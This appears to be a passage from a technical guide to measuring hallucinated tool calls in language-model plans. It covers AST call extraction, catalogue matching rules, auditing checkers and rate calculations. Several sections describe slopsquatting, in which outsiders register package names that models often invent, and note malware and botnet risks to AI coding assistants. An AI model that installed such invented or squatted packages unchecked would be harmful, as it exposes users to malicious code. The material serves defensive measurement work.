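A text search that looked up every word before a bracket would wrongly flag `crm.lookup_person`, `label` and `notify`. It would also fail to notice that the last line creates a calendar event. `getattr` is a Python built-in that fetches part of an object by name, and here it fetches `create_event`. These are the rules for each case:

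| Case | In the script | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Name inside a comment | `crm.lookup_person` | Ignore it. The parser discards comments. |
| Helper defined in the plan | `label` | Do not look it up, but check any calls inside its body. |
| Renamed import | `notify` | Replace it with `mail.send`, then look that up. |
| Method on a returned object | `hits[0].download` | Undecidable, unless the catalogue records what the tool returns and which methods the result has. |
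| Call in a branch that never runs | `calendar.schedule_meeting` | Count it and mark it as unreachable. |
| Name built from a string | `getattr(calendar, action)` | Undecidable. |

The tree has seven Call nodes. Five remain after excluding the calls to the helper and to `getattr`, which is on this tester's list of allowed built-ins. Of these five, two are in the catalogue, one is out-of-catalogue and two are undecidable.

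The rule for renamed imports is uncontroversial, but a checker can easily misapply it. One of the checkers that Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested recognised a library's functions only when the library's name or usual abbreviation appeared in the call. It missed an invented parameter, `punctuation_pattern`, because the code had imported `CountVectorizer` directly and called it without the prefix.

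The helper rule has a loophole. A model can define its own `schedule_meeting` with an empty body and then call it. The call is valid Python and the checker skips it, but no meeting is scheduled. A careful tester will list helpers that do nothing.

The rule that calls in unreachable branches count is open to argument. A call to `calendar.schedule_meeting` under `if False` does no harm because it never runs, so someone studying harm to users might leave it out. A measurement of what models write should include it, since the model produced the name after being given the tool list. Excluding unreachable branches would also work only in trivial cases like `if False`, because most conditions depend on data that the checker does not have.

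The checker labels a call "undecidable" when it cannot tell from the text of the plan whether the call is valid or hallucinated. The label keeps guesses out of both counts, and the study should report how many calls received it. In everyday Python, many of these calls will be harmless, such as `names.append("Ana")`, which adds an item to a list. The tester can put common methods like `append` on the allowed list, but the checker will then miss an invented tool method with the same name.

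More analysis can shrink the undecidable group. In the script, both halves of `"create" + "_event"` are fixed text, so a more advanced checker could join them. It could also follow a function that the plan stores in a variable or passes to a helper. *PyCG* (Salis, Sotiropoulos and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that follows functions in this way. It records every assignment between functions, variables, classes and modules, and repeats the process until it finds nothing new. It ignores conditions and treats every branch as possible. In tests, about 99.2% of the links it reported between a caller and a function were correct, but it found only about 69.9% of the links that existed. Plans are much shorter than the Python packages in that test and should be easier to trace. But a call that the checker misses is left out of both the total and the flagged calls, so the final rate doesn't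 show the omission.

### Running the plan with stand-ins

When the text of a plan doesn't show which tool a call names, running the plan may reveal it. The tester replaces every tool with a stand-in that records the call and returns a made-up result, without affecting anything outside the test. *Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method for 395 tasks on four web services, including Slack and Google Calendar. Software intercepted each request before it left the machine and saved its address, method and arguments for comparison with the service's specification and a reference answer. An address missing from the specification counted as "illegal", while a real address that did not match the reference counted only as incorrect. The models were given no documentation. Among the open models that produced code that ran, between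 14 and 39% of the addresses were illegal.

Running the script with stand-ins would show that its last line calls `calendar.create_event`, but the run would never reach `calendar.schedule_meeting`. In a plan that contains `if hits:`, the made-up search result determines which calls take place. A run wouldn't help with `hits[0].download()` either, because whether the method exists depends on what the tester made the stand-in return. It makes sense, then, to extract the calls from the tree first and use a run only for names that are still unresolved. The stand-ins should accept any function name, since otherwise the first unknown call ends the run and hides the calls after it.

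### The origin of the method in Gorilla

This way of detecting hallucinated calls goes back to *Gorilla*, a 2023 study of calls to machine-learning libraries. Patil and colleagues built a database of 1,645 calls from three public collections of models. They parsed each answer into a syntax tree and checked whether the relevant part was a sub-tree of any entry, with the same nodes in the same arrangement.

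For example, in the call `torch.hub.load('pytorch/vision', 'densenet121', pretrained=True)`, Patil and colleagues matched the function, the repository and the model name, and ignored `pretrained` because it is optional. For a second collection, TensorFlow Hub, they matched the function and a single argument holding the model's address. They counted an answer that matched no entry as a hallucination and a match with the wrong entry as an error. When asked for a way to turn speech into text, GPT-4 named a real repository but a model, `asr`, that does not exist there. Checking only function names would not have caught this. If an office tool takes the name of an action as an argument, that name should be checked too, and the catalogue should state which arguments identify the tool.

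The method depends on how complete the catalogue is. HuggingFace hosted about 203,681 models at the time, and the database contained 925 of them. A model missing from the database could easily be real, so Patil and colleagues used the looser check of the domain there. For TensorFlow Hub, they kept 626 of 801 models and dropped the rest for poor documentation. Under their definition, a working call to one of the other 175 would count as a hallucination. A closed tool catalogue avoids this problem because functions outside it are off limits by definition.

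In the version of the study published in 2024, Patil and colleagues compared the matching with human judgment on 100 answers from their own model. The program and the human reviewers accepted the same 78 answers and rejected the same 22. Only 72 of the answers ran, because some had faults in the surrounding code or installation problems. This is good evidence that the method can tell right answers from wrong ones. It is weaker evidence that the method correctly divides wrong answers into hallucinations and errors, which the comparison did not cover.

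Patil and colleagues evaluated only one call in each answer, even when the model had written supporting code around it. Their matcher therefore didn't have to trace results from one call to the next, handle helper functions, or examine branches. A plan of five or ten calls raises all three problems, and most of the pseudocode above deals with them.

### How well checkers perform on generated code

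Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Deterministic AST Analysis*, tested a checker similar to the one described here. It parses Python code, collects the imports and their abbreviations, and lists every call. It builds its catalogue automatically by loading each library, listing the public functions and recording the library's version. It then looks up each call in the catalogue and replaces any name it doesn't find with the closest one listed. It also adds missing imports and uses a few clues about intent, such as a file name ending in `.csv` in a call to a function that reads Excel files.

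The test set contained 200 short programs that GPT-5 wrote using five common libraries. 161 of the programs contained a hallucination and 39 were clean. The checker caught 141 of the 161 (87.6%) and raised no false alarms (100% precision). It repaired 124 of the faulty programs (77.0%). The whole run took less than 0.2 seconds on a laptop.

| Type of fault | Programs | Detected | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
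| Missing import | 48 | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| Misspelled or invented function | 110 | 84.5% | 70.0% |
| Real function, wrong for the context | 3 | 33.3% | 0% |

The second row is the closest to an out-of-catalogue call, and its 84.5% is low for a lookup in a list. One of the calls the checker missed was `plt.plotx`, which a check against a complete list of the plotting library's functions should have caught. Detection also varied by library, from 100% for three of them to 72.2% for the plotting library. Some repairs produced valid code that did the wrong thing. For example, the checker changed `np.arrya` to `np.array` when the task called for the average, `np.mean`.

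The checker's perfect precision rests on zero false alarms in only 39 clean programs, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%. Four in five programs in this test set were faulty, which makes any detector's precision look better. If only 5% of programs in daily use were faulty and the checker wrongly flagged 7% of the good ones, about 60% of its warnings would be false. That is a pessimistic case, but the test does not rule it out. The three types of fault tested also don't include invented parameters, so the figures don't measure how well the checker finds those.

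Miranda-Pena and colleagues got much less encouraging results when they ran two standard Python checkers, Mypy and Pyright, and a checker of their own on code that six models wrote to answer three sets of programming questions. Depending on the model and the questions, the tools caught between 14 and 85% of the hallucinated uses of libraries. The researchers then examined 600 cases by hand. On a set of data-science questions, Mypy or Pyright had flagged 56.7% of the sampled hallucinations, but only 37.6% for the right reason. In the other flagged cases, the tool had reported a different problem in the same program. The researchers estimated that an ideal checker of this kind could catch at most 77.0% of the hallucinations on those questions and 48.5% on the hardest set.

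The two studies' results differ because Khati and colleagues chose examples of the faults their program was built to find, whereas Miranda-Pena and colleagues took whatever the models produced. Miranda-Pena and colleagues also count passing the wrong type of data to a real function as a hallucination, and a checker often cannot detect this without running the program. Neither study used plans with a closed tool catalogue. Detection should be nearer the top of these ranges when a checker only compares names against a short, complete list, but a tester should confirm this by labelling a sample of calls by hand. The tester should also record why the checker flagged each call, because a checker that is right for the wrong reason will not be reliable on the next plan.

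### Plans in plain prose

Some models write their plans as ordinary sentences, such as "Find the Acme contract. Look up their contact person. Schedule a meeting for next week and email the details." A plan like this contains no calls to extract, so a person or another model first has to decide which function each step refers to, and that decision can be wrong.

In code, `calendar.schedule_meeting` is a hallucinated call, but the phrase "schedule a meeting" in the third sentence is a good description of what `calendar.create_event` does, so it would be unfair to count it. The same sentence needs three calls, one to find a free slot, one to create the event and one to send the email, so even the number of calls depends on how the reader interprets it. A step written in prose is out-of-catalogue only if no listed function can perform it, as with "book a taxi". Such a step misrepresents what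 the model's tools can do, which is a different error from getting a function's name wrong.

The mapping can distort the rate in both directions. Let $h$ be the true share of steps that no function can perform. Let $m$ be the share of those steps that the mapper wrongly assigns to some function, and $f$ the share of good steps for which it wrongly finds none. The measured rate is then

$$r = h(1 - m) + (1 - h)f.$$

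With $h = 5\%$, $m = 30\%$ and $f = 4\%$, the measured rate is 7.3%, and more than half of the flagged steps are mapper errors. These values are only illustrative, but a small error rate on good steps can produce more flags than the real hallucinations do, because good steps are much more common.

A language model may be a poor mapper, though it is the obvious choice for a large study, because having the catalogue in its prompt can bias it towards picking something from it. The nearest evidence comes from a different task, in which Miranda-Pena and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3-mini to judge whether a piece of code would work without running it. It caught 6 to 73% of the faulty programs, depending on which model had written the code and for which questions. If a mapper's accuracy varied that much between the models being compared, it could easily reverse their ranking.

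If possible, the tester should ask for the plan in JSON or code. When only prose is available, two people should independently map each step to a function or to "no function", and the study should publish their rate of agreement and the finished mapping. The study should label the resulting figure separately and not average it with rates from plans that name their functions.

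## Matching names and the errors of exact comparison

Once the checker has a list of the calls in a plan, it looks up each function name in the tool catalogue. Researchers often call this an exact match. They also use that phrase for comparing the whole plan with a reference plan written in advance, but that comparison does not measure hallucinated calls.

### Comparing a plan with a reference plan

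Suppose the tester wrote this reference plan for the Acme request (without the arguments):

```
files.search
crm.get_contact
calendar.find_slot
calendar.create_event
mail.send
```

and the model wrote this one:

```
crm.get_contact
files.search
files.read
calendar.find_slot
calendar.create_event
mail.send
```

The model's plan has no errors. It looks up the contact first and opens the contract before booking the meeting, an order some users would prefer. All six names are in the catalogue, so the out-of-catalogue rate is 0 of 6. But a scorer that requires the same calls as the reference gives the plan zero, the same score as the earlier plan that called `calendar.schedule_meeting`.

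Scorers of this kind are common. The strict score in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) awards a point only when every call in the reference has a counterpart with the same name and arguments. *UniACE* (2026) reproduces instructions for a model judge that follows the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public ranking of models on tool calls. The instructions require function names to match "EXACTLY", including capitalization. The judge compares the names with the expected answer, not with the catalogue. The calls may come in any order, but their number must match, so the extra `files.read` alone would make the model's plan fail.

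*Forethought* (2026) describes two such cases from a test. In one, the task was to write a tweet that named two files and included a hashtag. The model checked its login status, which changes nothing, and then posted a tweet with the right file names and hashtag. In the other, the model fetched all of a user's tickets, including the one it needed, instead of fetching only that ticket. The exact-match scorer marked both answers wrong.

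Testers can reduce this problem by writing several reference plans and scoring each run against the closest one, as Kokane and colleagues did. *AuditKIT* (2026) describes software that does this and lets the tester choose how closely the arguments have to agree. The scores are fairer, but they can still hide hallucinations. One setting allows arguments beyond those in the reference, so a `mail.send` call with an invented `attachment` argument would count as correct. Recall, the share of reference calls that the model made, stays at 100% if the model makes all the right calls and then adds one to an invented function. Precision, the share of the model's calls that match the reference, would fall, but a harmless extra `files.read` would lower it by the same amount.

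Comparing a plan with a reference plan can still reveal omitted steps and calls to the wrong tool, so the score is worth reporting under a separate label, such as "agreement with the reference".

### False alarms and misses in a catalogue lookup

A checker that looks up names in the catalogue may flag a justified call (a false alarm) or pass a hallucinated one (a miss).

Some false alarms are the tester's fault. The catalogue file may lack an alias that the dispatcher accepts. Or a developer may have renamed a tool after the tester wrote the prompt, so the model used the old name from the prompt and the checker compared it with the new one. Other flags come from small differences in form, such as capital letters, underscores in place of dots, a missing namespace (the `calendar.` in `calendar.create_event`), or an added version suffix. Whether those count as false alarms depends on what the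 tester wants to know.

Gaps in the list of valid names can badly distort the measured hallucination rate. The best evidence comes from studies of packages, bundles of code that programmers download from a public registry. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, asked eight small models to recommend packages. Modules such as `os` and `math` come with Python and are not in its registry, so a checker that uses only the registry counts them as invented. With the models' default settings, this mistake raised the measured rate for Python from 24.7% to 32.3%.

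The mistake also affected some methods more than others. When the models received retrieved information about real packages, their rate was 11.5% with the correct list and 14.3% with the incomplete one. The incomplete list would therefore have overstated the benefit of retrieval, giving a drop of 18.0 percentage points instead of 13.2.

Aliases also cause errors in exact comparison. In the programming language Rust, a package's name in the registry can differ from its name in a program. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, searched the packages' repositories for these alternative names and added them to the list. Some repositories were unavailable, so they warn that the true hallucination rate is probably slightly lower than the one they report.

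Even with a perfect list, a lookup of names alone misses some errors. As the Acme plan showed, it passes calls to the wrong tool and calls with invented parameters. It also passes an invented name that happens to exist. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) gives the example of a model that recommends `tabula` for extracting tables from PDF files. The user needed `tabula-py`, but `tabula` is also a real Python package, which formats text tables and was last released in 2012.

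A model can guess a correct name in a closed catalogue too. If the search component leaves `files.read` off the visible menu and the model calls it anyway, the lookup succeeds even though the model had no information that the function existed. The tester can find such calls by comparing each name with both the menu and the catalogue. They are not out-of-catalogue calls, so they need a separate count.

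### Eight variants of one name

The choice of matching rule can change the result a great deal. If the model saw the name `calendar.create_event` in its prompt, a strict matcher accepts only that exact string. A normalised matcher ignores capitals, dots, underscores and hyphens, drops a version suffix, and fills in a missing namespace if only one function in the catalogue fits.

The fuzzy matcher accepts everything that the normalised one does. For other names it uses edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one name into another. If $d$ is the edit distance between names $a$ and $b$, their similarity is

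$$s = 1 - \frac{d}{\max(|a|, |b|)},$$

where $|a|$ and $|b|$ are the lengths of the names. This matcher accepts the closest name in the catalogue if $s$ is at least 80%.

| Name in the plan | What differs | Strict | Normalised | Fuzzy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Calendar.Create_Event` | Capital letters | Flag | Accept | Accept |
| `calendar_create_event` | Underscore for the dot | Flag | Accept | Accept |
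| `create_event` | No namespace | Flag | Accept | Accept |
| `calendar.create_event_v2` | Version suffix | Flag | Accept | Accept |
| `calendar.creat_event` | One letter missing | Flag | Flag | Accept |
| `calendar.add_event` | Old name, no longer an alias | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| `calendar.schedule_meeting` | Different words | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| `calendar.delete_event` | Opposite action | Flag | Flag | Accept |

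The strict matcher flags all eight names, the normalised matcher flags four, and the fuzzy matcher flags two. A study that reported only "hallucinated calls" could have used any of these matchers.

### How lenient the match should be

The best argument for strict matching is that many dispatchers, such as the engine in *ToolRLA*, reject any name that is not on their list. A plan with `calendar.creat_event` fails at the same step as a plan with `calendar.schedule_meeting`. A strict rate therefore predicts how often calls will fail because of their names. It is also easy to reproduce, because nobody has to decide which differences matter. Some tests require strict matching, including the Agent Planning Benchmark, which includes an instruction to flag any difference in spelling.

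Normalised matching is a better measure of whether the model identified the right function. A model that writes `calendar_create_event` has the right function but the wrong punctuation, whereas `calendar.schedule_meeting` suggests that it did not use the list or used it incorrectly. A developer can fix punctuation errors by changing the names in the prompt or having the dispatcher accept both forms, but neither change will stop a model from inventing functions.

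Differences in form can account for a large part of a rate based on exact comparison. Zheng and colleagues first set aside flagged names that were really parts of existing packages. In 32.96% of the remaining cases, the flagged name lacked hyphens that the nearest real name had, as with `httpresponse` and `http-response`. Ignoring hyphens would remove many of those flags, but the programs would still contain the wrong names.

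Normalisation can also merge the names of different functions. The `V2` in Microsoft's `shared_outlook.SendEmailV2` is part of the function's name, and dropping it could merge two functions that take different parameters. Before using a normalisation rule, the tester should apply it to the catalogue and look for entries that become identical. If a server offers both `web_search` and `websearch`, for example, the checker should look for an exact match first, and label a call undecidable if it matches neither name exactly but matches both after normalisation.

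Since the two rates answer different questions, a study should report both and the gap between them. With invented numbers, the record might look like this:

```
calls                            1,000
out-of-catalogue, strict            60   6.0%
out-of-catalogue, normalised        22   2.2%
gap                                 38   3.8 points
```

Here almost two-thirds of the failures come from the form of the name. Another model could have the same strict rate of 6.0% and a normalised rate of 5.8%, which would mean nearly all of its flagged names were inventions or misspellings. The study should publish its normalisation rules too, because different rules would give a different gap.

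### Why similar names are not enough

Fuzzy matching fails because it compares how names are spelled rather than what the functions do. The matcher accepted `calendar.delete_event` as a match for `calendar.create_event` because the names are four edits apart and 81% similar. It rejected `calendar.add_event`, a former name of the right function, which is 76% similar. The call to `calendar.schedule_meeting`, which probably meant the same thing as `calendar.create_event`, is ten edits away and scores 60%.

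Lowering the threshold would accept the old name but would still accept the deletion. Raising it above 81% would exclude `calendar.delete_event` here, but the tester would have to repeat this check for every pair of names in the catalogue, and long names with a single important word would remain a problem.

A fuzzy matcher used only for measurement makes the measured hallucination rate too low. The error is worse in a safety check before execution. Suppose a model plans to delete a meeting by calling `delete_event`, but the catalogue contains `create_event` and not `delete_event`. A fuzzy checker would approve the plan, and a reviewer who relied on its result would not learn that the model had tried to delete something. If the dispatcher used the same rule, it would create a second meeting. If the catalogue instead contained `delete_event` but not `create_event`, a request to book a meeting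 could delete one.

Embedding similarity has a related weakness. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, calculated so that texts with related meanings get similar numbers. Comparing embeddings can match `schedule_meeting` with `create_event`, which edit distance cannot. But creating an event and deleting one are also closely related in meaning, so a high score does not show that two functions do the same thing. *UniToolCall* (2026) describes a scorer that first looks for an exact match with a reference call and then accepts a semantic match with a score of at least 0.7. A threshold like that is risky for function names, though it may be reasonable for the wording of an email subject.

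Real catalogues can contain equally awkward pairs. Qi and colleagues deliberately tested models with `currency_conversion.get_rate` and `currency_conversion.get_rate_forecast`. The names share their first 28 characters and the descriptions overlap, but the first function returns a current exchange rate and the second returns a prediction.

A near match is also weaker evidence of misspelling when the list of real names is long. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, examined 104 package names that five models had all invented and found that 81 were within two edits of a real package. The two registries he used hold about five million names in total, so almost any short string has a close neighbour. Churilov concludes that a distance of two is little evidence of misspelling and uses a distance of one, which 54 of the names meet.

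Similar names are safer to use as hints than as automatic replacements. Communications of the ACM's *Nonsense and Malicious Packages* describes De-Hallucinator, a method for code that calls a company's own functions. When a model generates a call to a function that doesn't exist, the method finds real functions with similar names and adds them to the prompt for another attempt. The model then has to select one, whereas a fuzzy dispatcher replaces the name silently. A checker can similarly record the nearest real name beside each flagged call and keep the flag.

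### Mapping steps to the nearest permitted action

Some early work on planning for robots and simulated characters relied on this kind of replacement. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (2022), a language model such as GPT-3 wrote the steps of a task as free text. A smaller model then used embedding similarity to replace each step with the closest action the environment allowed. The researchers scored each plan on how much of it the environment could execute and how much of a human-written plan it reproduced in the same order.

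Replacing each step the model wrote with a permitted action name made sense at the time, because the planning models had no list of functions to copy from and wrote in ordinary English. But this replacement guarantees an out-of-catalogue rate of zero, so the rate does not show whether the model knew the available actions. Measuring the model requires saving its text before the replacement.

### What happens when anyone can add to the list

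A name lookup works because the developer decides what goes into the catalogue. With software packages, outsiders can add names too. Researchers call a reference to a nonexistent package a "package hallucination", and they detect it in much the same way as an out-of-catalogue call.

In *We Have a Package for You!*, the best-known study of hallucinated package names, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. They compared the packages the models recommended with lists from the two languages' public registries. Of 2.23 million recommendations, 440,445 (19.7%) were not on the lists. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones.

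In April 2026, Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models and found invented names in 3.63 to 5.02% of package mentions. DeepSeek V3.2, whose weights anyone can download, had a rate of 4.80%, so the figure of 21.7% no longer describes the best open models. However, 16 of the 17 models tested in *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) went along with a prompt that asked for help with a package that does not exist.

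Spracklen and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds. Anyone can publish a package, so an invented name may already be on the registry. Invented names are also fairly predictable. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced invented names, 43% of those names appeared in all ten attempts. An outsider could collect such names and publish harmful code under them.

Several reports from 2026 show that this is a practical concern. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen describes registering a package name that a language model had made up. By then, 237 public code repositories referred to the name, and his empty package began to receive downloads. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) extends the concern to other resources that agents fetch by name, such as code repositories. OECD's *HalluSquatting Attack Exploits AI Coding Assistants to Spread Botnet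 Malware* (2026) records the same research in a public database of AI incidents.

Registration still seems uncommon. Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 invented names, or about 1%, had appeared on a registry within roughly six months. At least one of these packages contained malware. He did not inspect most of the others, and some people reserve names to protect users. He also found that the models suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware.

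The existence of a name is therefore no longer evidence that the model was right to use it. A checker that consults the live registry would pass those 25 names today, although none of them existed when the models wrote them. Churilov therefore compared the date of each package with the date of the model's answer and counted a name as hallucinated if the package came later. Comparing dates does not catch `tabula`, which existed all along but does something else. For an open registry, a tester needs a list of approved packages as well as a list of existing ones.

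A tool catalogue is already a list of approved functions, unless the developer connects outside servers and automatically accepts whatever tools they offer. In that case, a server's owner could add a function under a name that models often invent. Checking plans against a saved, reviewed catalogue prevents this.

### Auditing the checker

Even a simple lookup needs checking by hand, because mistakes in the list or the parser are easy to overlook. For example, the first three versions of Churilov's study compared names with old, fixed lists. When he checked the names again in November 2026, every model's rate fell by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of flagged mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 he removed, 189 were correct import statements for real packages whose module name differs from the package name. Another 51 referred to packages that already existed when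 the model wrote the code.

Reading the most frequent flagged names can reveal a fault. The ten most common in the study by Zheng and colleagues include `trefcell`, `tu32`, `ttcplistener`, `thashset` and `tpoll`, which together account for 1,348 flagged mentions. Without the first letter, these are all standard Rust types. The most likely explanation is that the parser turned a tab character into the letter "t", in which case the models did not invent these names.

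A proper audit uses random samples of both flagged and unflagged calls. The flagged sample shows the checker's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. The unflagged sample is also needed to estimate recall, the share of all hallucinated calls that the checker finds. Auditors should read whole plans when drawing the unflagged sample, because the checker's list omits calls that the parser failed to extract, which are a common source of misses. For *StateMirror*, 288 of the 390 hallucinated calls that the checker missed were due to failures in extracting code and commands or in reconstructing files, before any lookup.

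Two people should label the sample independently, without seeing the checker's verdict. The study should report their raw agreement and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The correction matters when hallucinated calls are rare. Two people who each flagged 5% of calls at random would agree 90.5% of the time and have a kappa of about zero. In the *StateMirror* study, two annotators sorted the hallucinated calls from the agents' logs by cause. They agreed on 95.6% of them, with a kappa of 0.869, and a third person settled the rest. For plain name matching, agreement should be close to perfect. Frequent disagreement probably means that the rules for aliases or namespaces are unclear.

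The audit results can then correct the measured rate. Let $r$ be the share of calls that the checker flags, $R$ its recall, and $f$ the share of good calls that it wrongly flags. The estimated true rate is

$$h = \frac{r - f}{R - f}.$$

*StateMirror* provides realistic values. Its test set contained 1,401 hallucinated calls and 1,107 others. The checker found 1,011 of the hallucinated calls and wrongly flagged 64 of the others, so its precision was 94.0%, its recall was 72.16%, and $f$ was 5.78%. If it flagged 11% of the calls in a new set of logs, the corrected rate would be

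$$h = \frac{0.1100 - 0.0578}{0.7216 - 0.0578} \approx 0.079,$$

or 7.9%. Only about 52% of its flags would be correct, compared with 94% in the test, where 56% of the calls were hallucinated.

This correction is accurate only if the value of $f$ is. The good calls in the test set came from actions that the researchers had picked out as likely failures, and ordinary calls are probably easier to judge. If the checker wrongly flagged only 1% of ordinary good calls, the same measured rate of 11% would correspond to a true rate of about 14%, so the correction would raise the measured rate instead of lowering it.

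Auditing calls from the study itself is therefore better than borrowing another study's error rates. To estimate the number of hallucinated calls, the tester can multiply the number of flagged calls by the precision found in the sample, multiply the number of unflagged calls by the share found to be hallucinated, and add the results. The estimate for unflagged calls needs a large sample. If annotators read 300 unflagged calls and find no hallucinations, the true share could still be as high as about 1%. In a study that reports a rate of 2%, the checker could then have missed a third of the hallucinated calls.

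## Turning flagged calls into a rate

A tester can turn one set of flags into several different percentages, because the denominator can be calls, plans, names or errors. Suppose the office assistant wrote four plans and the checker flagged five calls in them:

```
plan    calls   out-of-catalogue
1         5     1   calendar.schedule_meeting
2         5     0
3        10     4   crm.lookup_person, four times
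4         5     0
total    25     5
```

Between them, the plans also use all six functions in the catalogue and contain three errors of other kinds, such as invented parameters. A study could report any of these figures:

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-level rate | Flagged calls / all calls | 5/25 = 20% | How often does the model write a name that is not in the catalogue? |
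| Plan-level rate | Plans with at least one flagged call / all plans | 2/4 = 50% | How often does a user get a plan with such a call in it? |
| Distinct-name rate | Different invented names / different names used | 2/8 = 25% | How varied are the inventions? |
| Share of errors | Flagged calls / all errors | 5/8 = 62.5% | When the model makes an error, how often is it this kind? |

### Rates over calls, plans and names

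Let $M$ be the number of plans, and let plan $i$ contain $n_i$ calls, of which the checker flags $h_i$. The two main rates are

$$\text{call-level rate} = \frac{\sum_i h_i}{\sum_i n_i}, \qquad \text{plan-level rate} = \frac{\text{number of plans with } h_i > 0}{M}.$$

The call-level rate better measures how the model writes tool names. The plan-level rate is closer to what a user experiences, because a strict dispatcher stops at the first out-of-catalogue call, so the other three in plan 3 have no effect.

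Some studies calculate a rate for each plan and average the results, which gives $(20 + 0 + 40 + 0)/4 = 15\%$ in this example. This average gives every plan the same weight, while the call-level rate gives long plans more. Djire and colleagues report both versions for package names. When a small Qwen model recommended Rust packages, 63.1% of all the names did not exist, but the average over prompts was 39.8%. They explain that the prompts with the longest lists tended to have the highest rates. Empty answers probably contribute too, since they count as zero in the average, as they do in the formula of Xu and colleagues. A small DeepSeek model averaged 0.98 names per Ruby prompt, so some of its answers must have been empty. Its rate was 40.8% over all names and 17.6% when averaged over prompts.

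The labels are not standard either. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) defines the "package hallucination rate" as the share of prompts that lead to at least one invented package, which corresponds to a plan-level rate. Djire and colleagues use the same term for the share of package names that do not exist.

The distinct-name rate counts each name once, however often the model writes it. According to Churilov, the 440,445 mentions of nonexistent packages in the study by Spracklen and colleagues contained 205,474 different names, and 81% of those names each appeared in only one model's output. Distinct names matter for security because an outsider could register each of them. For a closed catalogue, the number of distinct names is the number of aliases or renamed functions that might fix the problem, which is two in the example.

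The count of distinct names is more useful than the percentage. The number of real names cannot exceed the size of the catalogue, but the number of invented names keeps growing as the model writes more plans. If the office assistant wrote 10,000 plans with 40 different invented names, its distinct-name rate would be 87% (40 of 46 names), even if it wrote each of the 40 only once. Comparisons between models therefore need the same number of plans from each.

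Rates for other faults may need a smaller denominator. A call to a function outside the catalogue has no schema, so the checker can look for invented parameters only in the remaining calls. Qi and colleagues calculate their rate of usage errors, $u$, only for cases in which the model selected the right tool. If $s$ is the rate of selection errors, the overall rate is

$$s + (1 - s)u.$$

With $s = 20\%$ and $u = 25\%$, the combined rate is 40%, not 45%, because $u$ applies only to the 80% of cases in which the model selected the right tool. Restricting the denominator in this way can also distort a comparison. If a new training method helps a model select the right tool more often, the denominator of $u$ grows to include the extra cases. If those cases are harder than the old ones, $u$ rises even though the model is no worse at filling in arguments. Qi and colleagues therefore repeated their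 comparison on the cases in which the model selected the right tool both before and after training. The methods they tested changed $u$ by at most 0.8 percentage points on those cases, compared with up to 1.5 points in the original analysis.

### From a call-level rate to a plan-level rate

Suppose that every call has the same probability $p$ of being out-of-catalogue, and that an error in one call makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. A plan of $n$ calls is free of such errors only if all $n$ calls are good, which has probability $(1-p)^n$. The plan-level rate is then

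$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

With $p = 2\%$, the plan-level rate is 9.6% for plans of five calls and 33.2% for plans of twenty. Two studies of the same model could report these different rates if one used longer tasks, so a plan-level rate is hard to interpret without the number of calls per plan.

The formula assumes that errors occur independently. For plans of equal length, the call-level rate alone limits $P$ to a range. The lowest value is $p$, when the flagged calls fill entire plans and leave the others clean. The highest is $np$, when no plan has more than one flagged call, or 100% if $np$ exceeds that. For twenty-call plans with $p = 2\%$, the range runs from 2% to 40%. Independence gives a value near the top, so if errors cluster in certain plans, the formula predicts too many affected plans.

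Errors cluster partly because some tasks are harder than others. If a fifth of the tasks have an error probability of 10% per call and the rest have none, the call-level rate is still 2%, but only 17.6% of twenty-call plans contain an error. Differences between calls within a plan do not lower the plan-level rate in this way. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that the independent-error model fails for long texts because a few key tokens carry most of the risk, while syntax and context make the others nearly certain. If the same is true of plans, 4 of the 20 calls might have an error probability of 10% and the other 16 none. The plan-level rate would then be 34.4%, slightly higher than if all calls had the same probability.

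Errors may also lead to more errors, because the model reads its own earlier text as it writes. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple approximation in which the probability of an error at step $t$ is

$$q_t \approx \bar{q}(1 + c)^{t-1},$$

where $\bar{q}$ is the probability when all earlier steps are correct and $c$ is the effect of earlier errors. With $\bar{q} = 2\%$ and $c = 0.1$, the probability at the twentieth step is about 12%. Nobody has fitted this formula to data, so it illustrates the mechanism without showing how strong it is.

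### Clustered errors in coding agents

The October 2026 *StateMirror* study reports enough figures to test the independence formula. Under its wide definition, any false assumption about the environment counts as a hallucination. For example, one agent wrote `from dvc import DVC` although the `dvc` package contained nothing called `DVC`.

The researchers started with a public collection of 80,036 runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent that fixes problems in Python projects. They kept at most one failed run and one successful run for each problem. Software then flagged the calls that ended in an execution error or that the agent's editor rejected, and human annotators decided which of these rested on a false assumption. The annotators never saw calls that rested on a false assumption but that the software did not flag, so the rate is probably too low by the study's own definition.

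| | Failed runs | Successful runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 3,560 | 838 | 4,398 |
| Calls | 107,308 | 13,493 | 120,801 |
| Calls per run | 30.1 | 16.1 | 27.5 |
| Hallucinated calls | 8,760 (8.2%) | 835 (6.2%) | 9,595 (7.9%) |
| Affected runs, if errors were independent | 92% | 64% | 90% |
| Affected runs, observed | 46.6% | 32.3% | 43.9% |

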